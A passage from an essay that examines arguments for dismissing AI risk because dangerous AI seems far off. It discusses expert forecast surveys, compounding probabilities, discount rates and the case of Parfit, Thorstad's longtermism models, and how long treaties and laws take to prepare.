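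Published predictions probably make the field look more overoptimistic than it was. AI Impacts, a group that studies such forecasts, says in *Accuracy of AI Predictions* that optimistic people are more likely to become AI experts, and optimistic predictions are more likely to get published. When Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists in the 1970s, most did not expect human-level AI by 2014. Armstrong and Sotala's data set apparently counts that whole survey as one prediction, the same as a single enthusiast's guess. AI Impacts judges predictions about AI to be less reliable than many other kinds but "still potentially fairly informative".

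A forecaster can reason well and still keep moving the predicted date back. Suppose someone thinks AI has a 3.4 percent chance of arriving in any given year, because it depends on a discovery that could come at any time. That person's median will be 20 years away every year until AI arrives. But if 3.4 percent had been the true rate all along, the chance of 60 years passing without AI would have been one in eight. The long wait is therefore moderate evidence that the rate was too high, at least for those 60 years.

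All this is a good reason to give little weight to a bare claim that AGI is 20 years away, but it doesn't show that AGI won't arrive in the next 20 years. The old forecasts failed because people were too confident about something they didn't understand, and a confident forecast that AGI won't arrive by then could fail for the same reason.

### Etzioni's survey

In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, turned a 25-year limit into an argument about what experts believe. He wanted to answer Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which cited surveys of AI researchers. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the details. In March of that year, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent one question on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, an honour for researchers with long and significant contributions to the field. It quoted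 Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which is close to the one used here, and asked when they thought "we" would achieve it. Eighty Fellows replied, or 41 percent:

| Answer | Share | Number of Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* that September, under a headline saying that the experts don't think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity. He drew that conclusion from the Fellows' dates by describing anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", which makes 92.5 percent of them appear to see no danger worth discussing.

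The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell objected in the same magazine, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, that Etzioni hadn't asked anyone about a threat. Russell was one of the Fellows who had answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni's article counted one of the best-known people worried about AI as unworried. He and Dafoe wrote that, by the same logic, people should ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. They added that the headline could equally have been that 75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable. That is a slight exaggeration, since predicting something isn't the same as thinking it inevitable, but it is closer to the question Etzioni had asked.

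Dafoe and Russell were less careful about the rival survey, by Vincent Müller and Bostrom. They wrote that more than half of the most-cited AI researchers who replied saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would be "on balance bad" or an existential catastrophe. Combining two such different outcomes doesn't show how many people feared the second. Walsh (2017) notes in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* that only 29 of the survey's 170 respondents came from the most-cited group. Another 72 had attended a conference on AGI and tended to give earlier dates for human-level AI than the rest, so Etzioni had a fair reason to want a different sample.

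The answers he offered were the bigger problem. "More than 25 years" covers both 26 years and 500, and he didn't ask for probabilities. A Fellow who saw a 40 percent chance of superintelligence within 25 years could honestly have ticked "more than 25 years", because that was still the more likely answer. The results therefore don't show how many Fellows were sure it would take that long.

Walsh, a computer scientist in Sydney, asked a more useful question a year later. He surveyed 200 authors from leading AI conferences, 101 robotics experts and 548 readers of the news site The Conversation. Like Müller and Bostrom, he asked for the dates by which there would be a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of a computer that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. That is an easier standard than superintelligence, and somewhat easier than AGI as defined here. These are the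 median answers:

| Group | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom's respondents, 2012–13 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Walsh's AI experts, 2017 | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Walsh's robotics experts, 2017 | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| Walsh's non-experts, 2017 | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

These forecasts are now history, and many people have moved their dates a long way since. What matters here is their shape. Walsh's AI experts were cautious by the standards of the time, with a 50 percent date 44 years away, but they also gave a 10 percent chance within 18 years. Drawing a straight line between those two answers gives a chance of roughly one in five by 2041, the end of Etzioni's 25 years. Someone can sincerely say "probably not for 40 years" and still think there is a real chance within 20. (The passing of Müller and Bostrom's first date, 2022, doesn't count for much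 against them, since a 10 percent forecast should fail nine times out of ten.)

Etzioni's position was milder than his headline. Inverse quotes him calling malevolent AI "a reasonable thing to think about" on a time frame of 50 or 100 years or more. In a published response to Dafoe and Russell, he apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and he defended the use of data in arguments about AI risk but did not defend the 25-year horizon.

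Strangely, a fixed horizon can also make a person start worrying about a danger they used to ignore, simply because time has passed. AI that arrives in 2045 was 29 years away when Etzioni wrote, so it lay beyond his horizon. Ten years later, in October 2026, it is less than 20 years away and counts even for someone who uses the near-date argument, though the danger itself may be no different.

Dafoe and Russell's most important point was that Bostrom's case didn't rest on dates. Bostrom writes that it is "no part of the argument" that a big breakthrough is near or that anyone can predict precisely when one will come. Dafoe and Russell trace the underlying problem to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who in 1960 described the danger of giving a machine an objective that its makers had specified badly. When they wrote, 56 years later, nobody had solved it. Wiener had therefore said something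 useful about AI more than half a century ahead, though it was about a kind of problem rather than a date. A sceptic can reply that the problem may turn out to be harmless, or easy to fix once the machines exist. That is a reasonable position about the conditional risk, but the unreliability of timelines doesn't support it.

They also tell the story of Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the leading nuclear physicist of his time, who on 11 September 1933 dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story is only an illustration. Muehlhauser complains that people on both sides of the argument about long-range forecasting mostly swap anecdotes, and a sceptic could easily answer this one with failed predictions of AI.

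### Being sure that AI is far away

Byrnes's answer to Mitchell in *Munk AI debate* was that nobody should be 99 percent sure that a given level of AI is more than 30 years away. It helps to see how demanding that level of confidence is. If AI has the same chance f of arriving in every year, the chance that it arrives within T years is

1 − (1 − f)^T

To be 99 percent sure that AI won't arrive within 30 years, someone has to put the annual chance at no more than about 1 in 3,000. An annual chance of 1 in 200 becomes 14 percent over 30 years, and 1 in 100 becomes 26 percent. People often underestimate how quickly small risks add up. When Tetlock's forecasters gave a change at least a 10 percent chance of happening within 5 years, their estimates for 10 and 25 years were mostly lower than compounding that chance would imply.

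Byrnes asks readers to look back from 2023 to 1993, when deep learning was an obscure field and people boasted of home computers with 8 megabytes of memory. He agrees with Mitchell that language models are a dead end, but he points out that other researchers are working on causal reasoning, intuitive physics, learning through a body and much else. To be certain enough to justify a probability of 1 in 3,000, she would have to rule out all of those lines of research, along with any that someone might start in 2035.

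Byrnes also objects to treating 30 years as unforeseeable. Climate scientists routinely discuss 2053 and 2100, cities plan infrastructure that far ahead, people save for retirement, and one American military programme has plans into the 2080s. These examples show that planning 30 years ahead can be sensible, but not that AI is as predictable as the climate. Climate scientists can use well-tested physics, and a pension saver only has to assume that old age will come. Insurance is a better comparison, because people insure a house for decades without knowing whether or when it will burn down, though insurers at least have records of past fires.

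The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell has made a more minimal argument that doesn't require a 30-year forecast. He argues that nothing in principle prevents people from building superintelligence, and that nobody can be confident it is more than a decade away. Reasonable people should therefore assign at least a 1 percent chance to its arrival within five years. If people can't be confident of surviving such a technology, even that chance is a credible near-term risk that deserves urgent investigation and some precautions.

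If this is right, even someone who considers only the next 5 to 20 years has a reason for concern. If the risk merely stayed at 1 percent per five years, it would add up to about 4 percent over 20 years and 18 percent over a century.

One critic of Chappell's argument rejects the 1 percent because superintelligence could arrive in any of a huge number of future decades. The critic argues that each decade should therefore start with a probability far below 1 percent, and that only strong evidence should raise it. The critic sees hardly any such evidence, because language models can't work out what they don't know and efficiently learn it, most of the ideas behind them are old, and rapid early progress in a field is a poor predictor of later progress. Computing had seemed to be advancing quickly in 1843, when Ada Lovelace warned against exaggerated ideas of what Charles Babbage's planned Analytical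 Engine could do, but the first general-purpose electronic computer was still a century away.

Giving superintelligence less than a 1 percent chance of arriving in each future decade is a strong forecast, even if such a low prior sounds modest. If the chance is spread evenly over the decades, they must stretch over more than a thousand years, with a median arrival more than five centuries away. The only other way to get such low numbers is to think that superintelligence will probably never arrive. Either view may be true, but neither follows from admitting that we don't know when or whether it will arrive.

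It is also unclear why every decade should start out equally likely to produce superintelligence. Chappell replied that superintelligence is more likely in a decade that follows surprising progress, when a fair number of experts think it could come soon, than in a decade picked at random. That seems right. Lovelace's warning was sound, but the long wait that followed wouldn't have refuted someone in 1843 who gave rapid progress in computing a 1 percent chance. And while nobody managed to finish Babbage's engine, several of the world's largest companies are now trying to build AGI.

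Even so, no one has to accept the figure of 1 percent. Another participant in the same exchange, leaving the detailed arguments about AI aside, started from a 25 percent chance of AGI within a century, or 2.5 percent per decade. The participant said that even a fifth of that for the next decade would be worth worrying about, but a fifth is 0.5 percent, below Chappell's figure. The possibility that other people are right raises the estimate. If someone gives only a 10 percent weight to forecasters who see a 10 percent chance within five years, that alone contributes 1 percentage point. The critic called this an appeal to authority and noted that AI companies have strong financial reasons to say that AGI is close. That is a good reason to give the companies' forecasts less weight, but some of the people making similar forecasts have no product to sell, and ignoring them all would take a lot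 of confidence in one's own judgment.

A further objection is that a forecast of 1 or 2 percent is unfalsifiable. If superintelligence doesn't arrive by 2035, someone who gave it 2 percent can claim to have been right, and so can someone who gave it 0.002 percent. This is true of any single forecast of an unlikely event. Researchers can get round it by scoring a forecaster on many questions, as Tetlock did, but there is no large set of past cases of superintelligence to practise on. Both forecasts should therefore be treated as personal judgments, though someone who gives 0.002 percent is claiming to know far more.

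### Pascal's mugging

One of Byrnes's readers argued that anyone who rules out AGI arriving soon should have to be sure enough to bet their life on it. Another replied that this came close to Pascal's mugging, because nobody would bet their life against some theories of unimaginable present suffering either, so the same standard could let those theories dictate everyone's priorities. The first reader answered that the argument was only about how much certainty optimists need. With 8 billion people alive, the reader said, even a 0.0001 percent chance of extinction means 8,000 expected deaths, so anyone who says that all will be well has a heavier burden of proof.

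The same objection applies to this calculation. Nobody can tell whether the chance of an AI catastrophe is at least one in a million or only one in a billion, so the 8,000 deaths could as easily be 8. One can also invent any number of other one-in-a-million disasters, including some that worrying about AI might cause. The argument applies equally well to all of them, so it can't help anyone decide what to do.

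But concern about AI doesn't depend on such tiny probabilities. If superintelligence has a 1 percent chance of arriving within five years and a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it does, the risk is 1 in 1,000. That is a thousand times Ord's estimate of the risk from asteroids and comets over a whole century, and governments already pay astronomers to look for those. Most people would want precautions against a 1 in 1,000 danger to their own family over five years, so the objection has less force than it would if the risk mattered only when multiplied by billions of lives.

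A weakness in Chappell's argument is that a 1 percent chance of superintelligence arriving doesn't tell us how likely a catastrophe would be if it did. Someone who thinks, like LeCun, that superintelligence would almost certainly be safe could accept the 1 percent and still put the total risk at one in a million or less.

### How far apart the forecasts are now

The forecasts described earlier range from mid-2028, Kokotajlo's median for automated programming, to about 2055–2060, Erdil's median for much faster economic growth. A spread that wide makes near-certainty hard to defend in either direction.

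Forecasts differ partly because people are forecasting different events, and older surveys have the same problem. An extract from Ord's *The Precipice* in Nautilus reports that AI researchers in 2016 put the 50 percent date for AI that does every task better and more cheaply than human workers at 2061. Walsh's AI experts gave the same year for a machine that matches a typical human at most professions. The first milestone is much harder to reach than the second, so at least one of those dates can't be taken as precise.

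Forecasts also change quickly. Redwood Research roughly doubled its estimate of the chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. Forecasters should revise their estimates when they get new evidence, but an estimate that changes this easily could also fall by half.

Someone who is unsure which forecasters to trust can average their forecasts, weighted by trust. Of the two hypothetical forecasters from earlier, A gives dangerous AI a 70 percent chance of arriving within 20 years, and B gives it 10 percent. A reader who puts nine-tenths of their trust in B and one-tenth in A should give it a 16 percent chance. To get that down to 1 percent, the reader would have to reject A completely and conclude that even B's lower estimate is ten times too high.

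The same arithmetic applies to people who are sure that AI is near. A reader who puts nine-tenths of their trust in A gets a 64 percent chance that dangerous AI arrives within 20 years, which leaves a 36 percent chance that it arrives later or never. If they prepare only for an early arrival, they will have no plan for a large part of their own forecast.

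## Whether a later catastrophe counts for less

The second premise of the near-date argument is that later harm counts for less. Someone who holds it can accept that dangerous AI may arrive in 50 years and might then kill everyone, yet care less about it because it is 50 years away. Few people in the public debate defend this premise openly, but economists build something like it into most long-term calculations by using a discount rate.

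### How discounting works

A discount rate is the percentage by which a cost or benefit counts for less with each year of delay. At rate r, something T years away counts e^(−r × T) times as much as the same thing today. At 3 percent a year, $100 of flood damage in 50 years counts as about $22 of damage now.

Economists usually derive the rate from a rule named after Frank Ramsey, who published it in 1928. Greaves (2017), in *Discounting for Public Policy*, surveys the long dispute over its terms. The rule is

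r = δ + η × g

The growth rate of consumption per person is g. The term η (eta) describes how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, and if η is 2, a quarter as much. The term δ (delta) is pure time preference, which reduces the weight of people's welfare itself only because it comes later.

η × g is a good reason to discount future money. If people get 2 percent richer every year and η is 1, a dollar in 35 years will do half as much good as a dollar now, because the people who receive it will be twice as rich. But someone twice as rich doesn't lose only half as much by dying. Richer people also pay more for their own safety, so an economist who puts a money value on preventing a death should raise that value as incomes grow, and the increase roughly cancels η × g, leaving δ. If a precaution can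 wait, growth may still be a reason to let richer people pay for it later, but it doesn't make their extinction less bad.

The best-known dispute about these numbers was between the economists Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus, over climate change. Stern set δ at 0.1 percent a year in his 2006 review for the British government, while Nordhaus used 1.5 percent. Including η × g, Stern's total rate was about 1.4 percent and Nordhaus's about 5.5 percent, so $100 of damage a century away counts as about $25 at Stern's rate and 41 cents at Nordhaus's. Most of the gap between the total rates comes from η × g, which was 1.3 percent for Stern and 4 percent for Nordhaus. They were much closer on δ, the part that applies to deaths.

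Stern thought lateness alone was no reason to count welfare for less. He set δ at 0.1 percent only to allow for the chance that humanity would die out before the benefits arrived. Anyone who estimates the risk of extinction separately should therefore set Stern's δ to zero to avoid counting the same risk twice. Nordhaus chose his numbers so that the total discount rate would match the returns people earn on investments. Those returns are evidence of how people trade their own money now against money later, but not of whether a stranger's death in 2076 matters less than one in 2041.

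### The case for and against pure time preference

The philosopher Derek Parfit thought pure time preference indefensible, writing that "a mere difference in timing is in itself morally neutral". At a rate of 5 percent a year, a benefit two centuries away has less than a thousandth of the weight of the same benefit next year. In a 1992 essay, he and the economist Tyler Cowen asked readers to imagine learning at 21 that they must soon die of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted an extra helping of dessert. At any positive rate, her dessert could outweigh that death if the delay was long enough.

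Parfit considered six arguments for discounting and thought each rested on something other than time. For example, predictions about the further future are more often wrong, but that is a reason to lower the probability of the predicted harm, not to treat the harm as less bad. A forecaster who has already allowed for the chance that the feared AI never arrives or proves harmless shouldn't discount the catastrophe again for being uncertain. Many voters care less about the distant future, but that doesn't settle whether they are right to.

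The economist John Quiggin argued in *“Future generations” are already here* (Crooked Timber, 2012) that anyone who adds up people's welfare has no good reason to count later welfare for less. Many of the people who will be alive decades from now have already been born. At a discount rate of 1.5 percent a year, a year of life at age 60 counts for only 41 percent as much for a baby born today as for someone who is 60 now. Discounting therefore treats two living people unequally because one is younger.

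One of the two main arguments for a positive δ is that a δ of zero would require too much sacrifice from people alive today. In a simple growth model with η at 1.5, they would have to save two-thirds of their income for their more numerous descendants. Parfit replied that if there is a limit to the sacrifice anyone has to make, people should state it directly. A discount rate would also excuse them from preventing a distant disaster even when doing so required little sacrifice.

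The other argument is that people may favour those close to them. Parents may do more for their children than for strangers, so perhaps a generation may do more for its children than for people born 300 years from now. Mogensen, in *The Only Ethical Argument for Positive Delta?*, traces this idea to the economists Kenneth Arrow, Wilfred Beckerman and Cameron Hepburn. He also quotes Stern as saying that it is the only ethical argument with "some traction" for a positive δ.

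Parfit objected that favouring your own children doesn't entitle you to inflict grave harm on strangers. He also objected that the bonds weaken unevenly. Most people feel closer to their grandchildren than to their great-great-grandchildren, but would hardly distinguish between descendants 20 and 22 generations away, so the rate would have to fall with distance. Mogensen argues in the paper on which his talk was based that neither objection is decisive.

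Even if he is right, the argument gives little reason to discount an AI catastrophe 50 years away, because today's children and grandchildren would be among the dead. Partiality is also a doubtful excuse for people who build a dangerous machine, since they would be causing the harm rather than failing to prevent it.

The philosopher Joseph Heath has also defended a positive δ. *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?* examines his case and concludes that, for climate policy, a discount rate approximates the relevant concerns so poorly that economists should discard it. The arguments against pure time preference seem stronger when the harm is death. But economists who advise governments use positive rates, so how much difference those rates would make still matters.

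### A 10 percent risk in 50 years

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction 50 years from now. A risk of extinction 15 years from now would carry the same weight if it were 10 percent multiplied by e^(−δ × 35), because the two dates are 35 years apart. That is about 9.7 percent at Stern's δ, 5.9 percent at Nordhaus's and 1.7 percent at a δ of 5 percent a year.

So even at Nordhaus's rate, the distant risk counts as much as a risk of more than 1 in 20 within 15 years. Few people would defend a δ of 5 percent, which is closer to a total discount rate for money, but it is a useful upper limit because people sometimes apply a market rate to everything. The table shows the risk of immediate extinction that would count as much as a 10 percent risk at various times in the future.

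| Years away | δ = 0.1% | δ = 1.5% | δ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 9.9% | 8.0% | 4.7% |
| 50 | 9.5% | 4.7% | 0.8% |
| 100 | 9.0% | 2.2% | 0.07% |
| 200 | 8.2% | 0.5% | 0.0005% |
| 500 | 6.1% | 0.006% | under 1 in a billion |

There is no sharp point at which the risk stops mattering. If we call a risk negligible once it weighs less than an immediate risk of 1 in 1,000, a 10 percent risk of catastrophe becomes negligible when it is about 90 years away at a discount rate of 5 percent a year, 300 years away at 1.5 percent and 4,600 years away at 0.1 percent. Since the catastrophe would kill everyone, even 1 in 1,000 may be too high a threshold.

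The premise produces the near-date argument's 20-year cut-off only if δ is about 23 percent a year. At that rate, one death today would count as much as a hundred deaths in 20 years. Nobody who saves for a pension or worries about their children's old age consistently discounts the future that steeply.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, compare scenarios in which misaligned AI takes over and humanity dies out either at once or later. They find that, under a wide range of assumptions, a benevolent planner would pay a great deal to avoid the risk even if extinction was unlikely. In some cases the planner would prefer not to develop the AI at all. The main exception is when there is no upper limit to how much people's welfare can improve, because the gains from a good outcome can then outweigh the loss from extinction. Even in that case, the planner would pay to reduce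 the risk.

### Who would still be alive

A person who rejects pure time preference may still care much less about a distant catastrophe because they count only people alive now. Two-fifths of the world's population is under 25. United Nations age data and plausible survival rates give a rough estimate of how many of today's people will still be alive at later dates.

| Years from now | Share of today's people still alive | Average chance of dying in the catastrophe, if its risk is 10% | Discount rate with the same effect |
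|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 83% | 8.3% | 0.9% a year |
| 50 | 45% | 4.5% | 1.6% a year |
| 100 | about 0.3% | about 0.03% | nearly 6% a year |

The last row is the least certain, because it depends on how many of today's small children will live past 100. A medical breakthrough against ageing would raise all three shares.

Counting only people now alive discounts a catastrophe 50 years away about as much as Nordhaus's δ does. It discounts one 100 years away much more, because nearly everyone alive today will have died of something else by then. The implied discount rate therefore rises with distance in time, whereas Parfit's point about partiality would justify a rate that falls. The effect is larger than the table shows if we count years of life lost rather than deaths. Extinction in 2076 would deprive today's people of only about a fifth as many years of life as extinction tomorrow, because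 those still alive in 2076 will mostly be old.

For someone who cares only about their own survival, how far away a catastrophe can be and still matter depends on their age. A healthy 30-year-old has a good chance of living another 50 years, but an 80-year-old has almost none. A selfish 65-year-old might reasonably ignore catastrophes more than 20 years away. That limit would be an odd basis for public policy, and most selfish people aren't consistently selfish, because they care what happens to their children and to the work they leave behind. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler has argued that much of what people do now would seem pointless to them if they knew humanity would end soon after their own deaths.

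There is also a large middle ground between counting only people alive today and counting everyone who might ever exist. The UN projects that about 10 billion people will be alive a century from now. Extinction then would kill them, and someone can think that would be terrible without having any view about the trillions who would never be born. Only a strict form of the narrower view, which gives no weight to anyone not yet born, rules this out.

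However, giving weight to people further in the future doesn't always favour caution. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) weighs the benefits of research against the deaths that new technology might cause. In its preferred model, science would break even at a 0.12 percent increase in mortality, while the forecasts it uses imply an increase of only 0.002 to 0.04 percent. If the benefits last, counting generations beyond our grandchildren strengthens the case for science. This reasoning holds for disasters that humanity survives, but extinction would end the benefits too.

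### Alexander's case without future generations

Longtermism, as the philosopher William MacAskill now defines it, is the view that people should do much more to protect the interests of future generations. Strong longtermism is the view that this is the most important moral priority of our time. The blogger Scott Alexander argued in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022) that worry about AI catastrophe depends on neither view, though critics often assume it depends on one of them. He was addressing effective altruists, who try to find the most effective ways of doing good.

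Alexander started from a report in which Ajeya Cotra estimated a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50 percent chance by 2052. He stated the implication in terms he called deliberately inflammatory: "if you're under ~50, unaligned AI might kill you and everyone you know." Someone can find this alarming without having any opinion about people in the year 30,000. He thought longtermists and thoughtful people with shorter horizons would rarely disagree in practice.

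Alexander had to invent a case where longtermism would make a difference. Suppose you can either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain or have a 1 percent chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all 10 billion people. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, both options are worth 100 million lives to someone who counts only the people involved. A longtermist would choose the chance of preventing the war, because the war would also keep every later generation from being born. Alexander doubted that anyone would ever face such a choice.

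The economist Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, reaches a similar conclusion from what people pay for their own safety. Americans' choices imply that they would each give up about $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent risk of death, which is more than a year's GDP per person. If AI poses that risk over the next 20 years, spending 5 percent of GDP a year to reduce it could be justified, provided the spending works. In most of the scenarios he considers, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified even if future generations count for nothing. The commentator Matthew Yglesias, in Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*, likewise wrote that existential risk seems important "even without big philosophy ideas".

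These arguments are strong for a near risk but much weaker for one a century away. By Alexander's figures, a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse is worth 7,000 lives, which the best charities could save for about $30 million. If only people now alive count, the same chance of preventing an apocalypse 50 years away is worth about 3,150 lives, or $13.5 million. At a century away, it is worth about 20 lives, or $100,000. Someone persuaded only by the danger to themselves and everyone they know should therefore lose interest if dangerous AI turns out to be a century away. But if the 10 billion people alive at that time count equally, the value rises to 10,000 lives, or about $43 million, even without counting the generations after them.

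In his reply to Alexander, MacAskill recognized this weakness. He wrote that if AI progress slowed over the next ten years and the near-term risk no longer seemed high, people who had joined because of that risk might drift away instead of turning to the next most important problem. He preferred to promote the goal he actually believed in, which would still apply if the forecasts changed.

He also worried that people who care only about the present generation might conclude that AI should come faster, because they might think the chance of enormously long and happy lives was worth the danger. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, has since made a detailed argument of this kind, counting only people who already exist. He compares building superintelligence to having risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, in this case old age and disease.

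In a simple case, a person has 40 years left to live but would get 1,000 if superintelligence went well. On average, accepting any risk of death below 96 percent would gain them years of life. Discounting future years lowers that threshold a great deal, because most of the 1,000 years are far away. It falls to about 55 percent at a discount rate of 1.5 percent a year, and to about 14 percent at 5 percent. So in this case pure time preference makes a person more cautious about AI, although in the near-date argument it is a reason to worry less.

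Bostrom's models include discounting, safety progress and quality of life, and he still finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. The result depends on superintelligence being the only way to escape ageing soon, and he acknowledges that a medical breakthrough without superintelligence could justify waiting much longer. The result also favours the old and ill, who have least to lose. In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the case for speed "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

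### Thorstad's argument about later risks

People who count future generations often say that preventing extinction is astronomically important because extinction would destroy a vast future. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that a high risk of extinction weakens this case. If humanity is very likely to die out soon anyway, preventing one catastrophe saves only a short future.

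His simplest model gives each future century the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future, allowing for this century's risk, is v × (1 − r)/r. That equals the value of four centuries if the risk is 20 percent per century, and 999 centuries if it is 0.1 percent. If people reduce the risk in this century alone by a fraction f, the benefit is f × v, whatever the value of r.

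Halving a 20 percent risk adds 10 percentage points to humanity's chance of surviving the century, and survival is worth five centuries on average, so the benefit is half a century. Halving a 2 percent risk adds only one point, but survival is then worth 50 centuries, so the benefit is the same. Removing one percentage point instead does ten times as much good when the risk is 2 percent as when it is 20 percent.

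Worried longtermists can best avoid this conclusion by arguing that humanity is in a "time of perils", after which the risk will become very low. Thorstad calculates the value, on that assumption, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 percent. The figures below are in centuries of human life.

| Risk per century after the perilous period | Period lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
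|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The value of preventing a catastrophe is huge only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is tiny. Thorstad compares the situation to having a 20 percent chance of dying each day. It is worth spending a lot to survive if the danger lasts a weekend, but if it lasts a year, you will almost certainly die whatever you do and should try to enjoy the time you have.

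Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass so quickly. Carl Sagan and Toby Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad thinks they give too little detail about how this would reduce the risk so much. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies will spend more on safety. Thorstad replies that in Aschenbrenner's model the risk comes from consumption, whereas the main dangers come from technology. Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids, but Thorstad finds it hard to believe that a superintelligence in control of the Earth would be "stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists".

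The strongest reply to Thorstad is that a well-aligned superintelligence might end the time of perils by protecting humanity from every other danger. He sets this reply aside in a footnote as too complicated for the paper. McAleese assumed in his model of delay that AI would provide this protection. Cappelen and colleagues expect each new AI system to bring some further risk, in which case Thorstad's argument applies in full. If we are unsure which view is right, we should average over the possibilities, weighted by their probability. Even a 10 percent chance that the later risk falls to 0.01 percent within two centuries makes the reduction worth at least 16 centuries of human life.

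Thorstad's argument also has little bearing on whether a catastrophe matters less in 50 years than in 15. The chance that something else destroys humanity first acts like a discount rate, and he suggests that it could replace pure time preference for people who want to give less weight to the far future. But a risk of 20 percent per century equals a discount rate of about 0.22 percent a year, which reduces the weight of a catastrophe 50 years away by about a tenth. The discount becomes important over thousands of years.

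Thorstad disputes the claim that reducing extinction risk is astronomically valuable, but he accepts that some of this work may be worthwhile for its benefits to people alive today. Even in the least favourable column of the table, cutting the risk from 20 to 18 percent is worth ten years of life for all of humanity. In *David Thorstad*, an interview with Pierson and Gibert, he noted that effective altruists increasingly argue that people don't have to be longtermists to worry about AI. Separately, he doesn't think the risk is very high.

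*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) makes the related claim that acknowledging extinction risk reduces the incentive to prevent it. This can be true of investments that pay off only if humanity survives. It is less plausible as advice to someone who could remove most of the danger, because they would gain the longer future that the danger had made unlikely.

### Barnett's argument about predictable effects

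Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, concentrates on the near future for a more practical reason. He argues that only a policy's short-term effects are predictable enough to guide decisions. On this view, governments should judge AI policy mainly by its effects on people alive now or born soon, including patients who would die if a slowdown delayed new medicines, and give little weight to speculation about effects over millions of years.

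He is right about most policies. Nobody can say whether a tax cut in 2026 will make people better or worse off in 2226, because later events will outweigh or reverse its effects. Extinction is different because nothing can reverse it. If everyone dies in 2060, nobody will be alive in 2226. It is still hard to predict whether a policy adopted now will change the chance of extinction in 2060, but doing so doesn't require forecasting anything after that.

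The strength of Barnett's argument therefore depends on when the danger comes. If dangerous AI could arrive within ten years, a policy's effect on the risk is itself a short-term effect, and governments must consider it by his own standard. The case for faster medical progress also requires estimating that effect, because patients won't benefit from a cure if the AI that discovers it kills them. If dangerous AI is a century away, his argument is much stronger. A law passed today could easily be irrelevant to machines built in 2126, or even make them more dangerous. But this is an objection to particular laws, and the deaths of the 10 billion people those machines might kill would still matter just as much.

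## What can usefully be done decades ahead

Barnett's doubt about laws for machines that don't exist yet leads to the third premise of the near-date argument, that nobody can do anything useful so far in advance. Whether this is true depends partly on lead time, which is how long a defence takes to prepare. As with an asteroid, work should start when the time left is no longer than the lead time, with a margin for error in both estimates. Nobody knows either number for AI, so we have to use probabilities when applying this rule.

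Forecaster B gives dangerous AI a 10 percent chance of arriving within 20 years and an 80 percent chance within 100. Suppose B spreads the probability evenly over the first 20 years and evenly over the next 80, and a defence takes 20 years to build. If work starts today, the AI has a 10 percent chance of arriving before the defence is ready. If work starts in ten years, that chance is about 19 percent. B's median arrival date is about 66 years away, so someone who planned by the median alone would wait 46 years before starting. There is about a one in three chance that the AI would have arrived by then.

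So even someone with a long timeline can lose a lot by waiting. But the loss disappears if a reliable warning comes at least 20 years before the AI does. The case for waiting therefore depends on whether the warning will come early enough to cover the lead time.

### How long laws and treaties take

In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), Bengio replies to people who think AGI is possible but decades away. His main reason for not waiting is that laws, regulators and treaties take "many years, if not decades" to put in place, and nobody knows when AGI will emerge. He gives no examples, but examples to test this claim are easy to find.

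| Measure | Starting point | In force | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Negotiators set up a working group, 1980 | 1997 | 17 years |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | Chemists published the first warning, 1974 | 1989 | 15 years |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Ireland raised the idea at the United Nations, 1958 | 1970 | 12 years |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission published its proposal, 2021 | 2024 | 3 years |
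| Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident | The Chernobyl reactor exploded, April 1986 | October 1986 | 6 months |

How long a treaty takes depends partly on the starting point one chooses. Counting from the bombing of Hiroshima, the Non-Proliferation Treaty took 25 years to enter into force. Work also continues after a treaty enters into force, and governments finished destroying their declared chemical weapons only in 2023.

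Bengio's claim holds for the treaties that made powerful states or industries give something up, but it is too pessimistic about narrow agreements made after a disaster. The accident convention only required governments to tell one another about radioactive releases, and Chernobyl had just shown why they should. Expecting governments to move that fast on AI means relying on a disaster that is severe enough to make them agree but still leaves them able to act.

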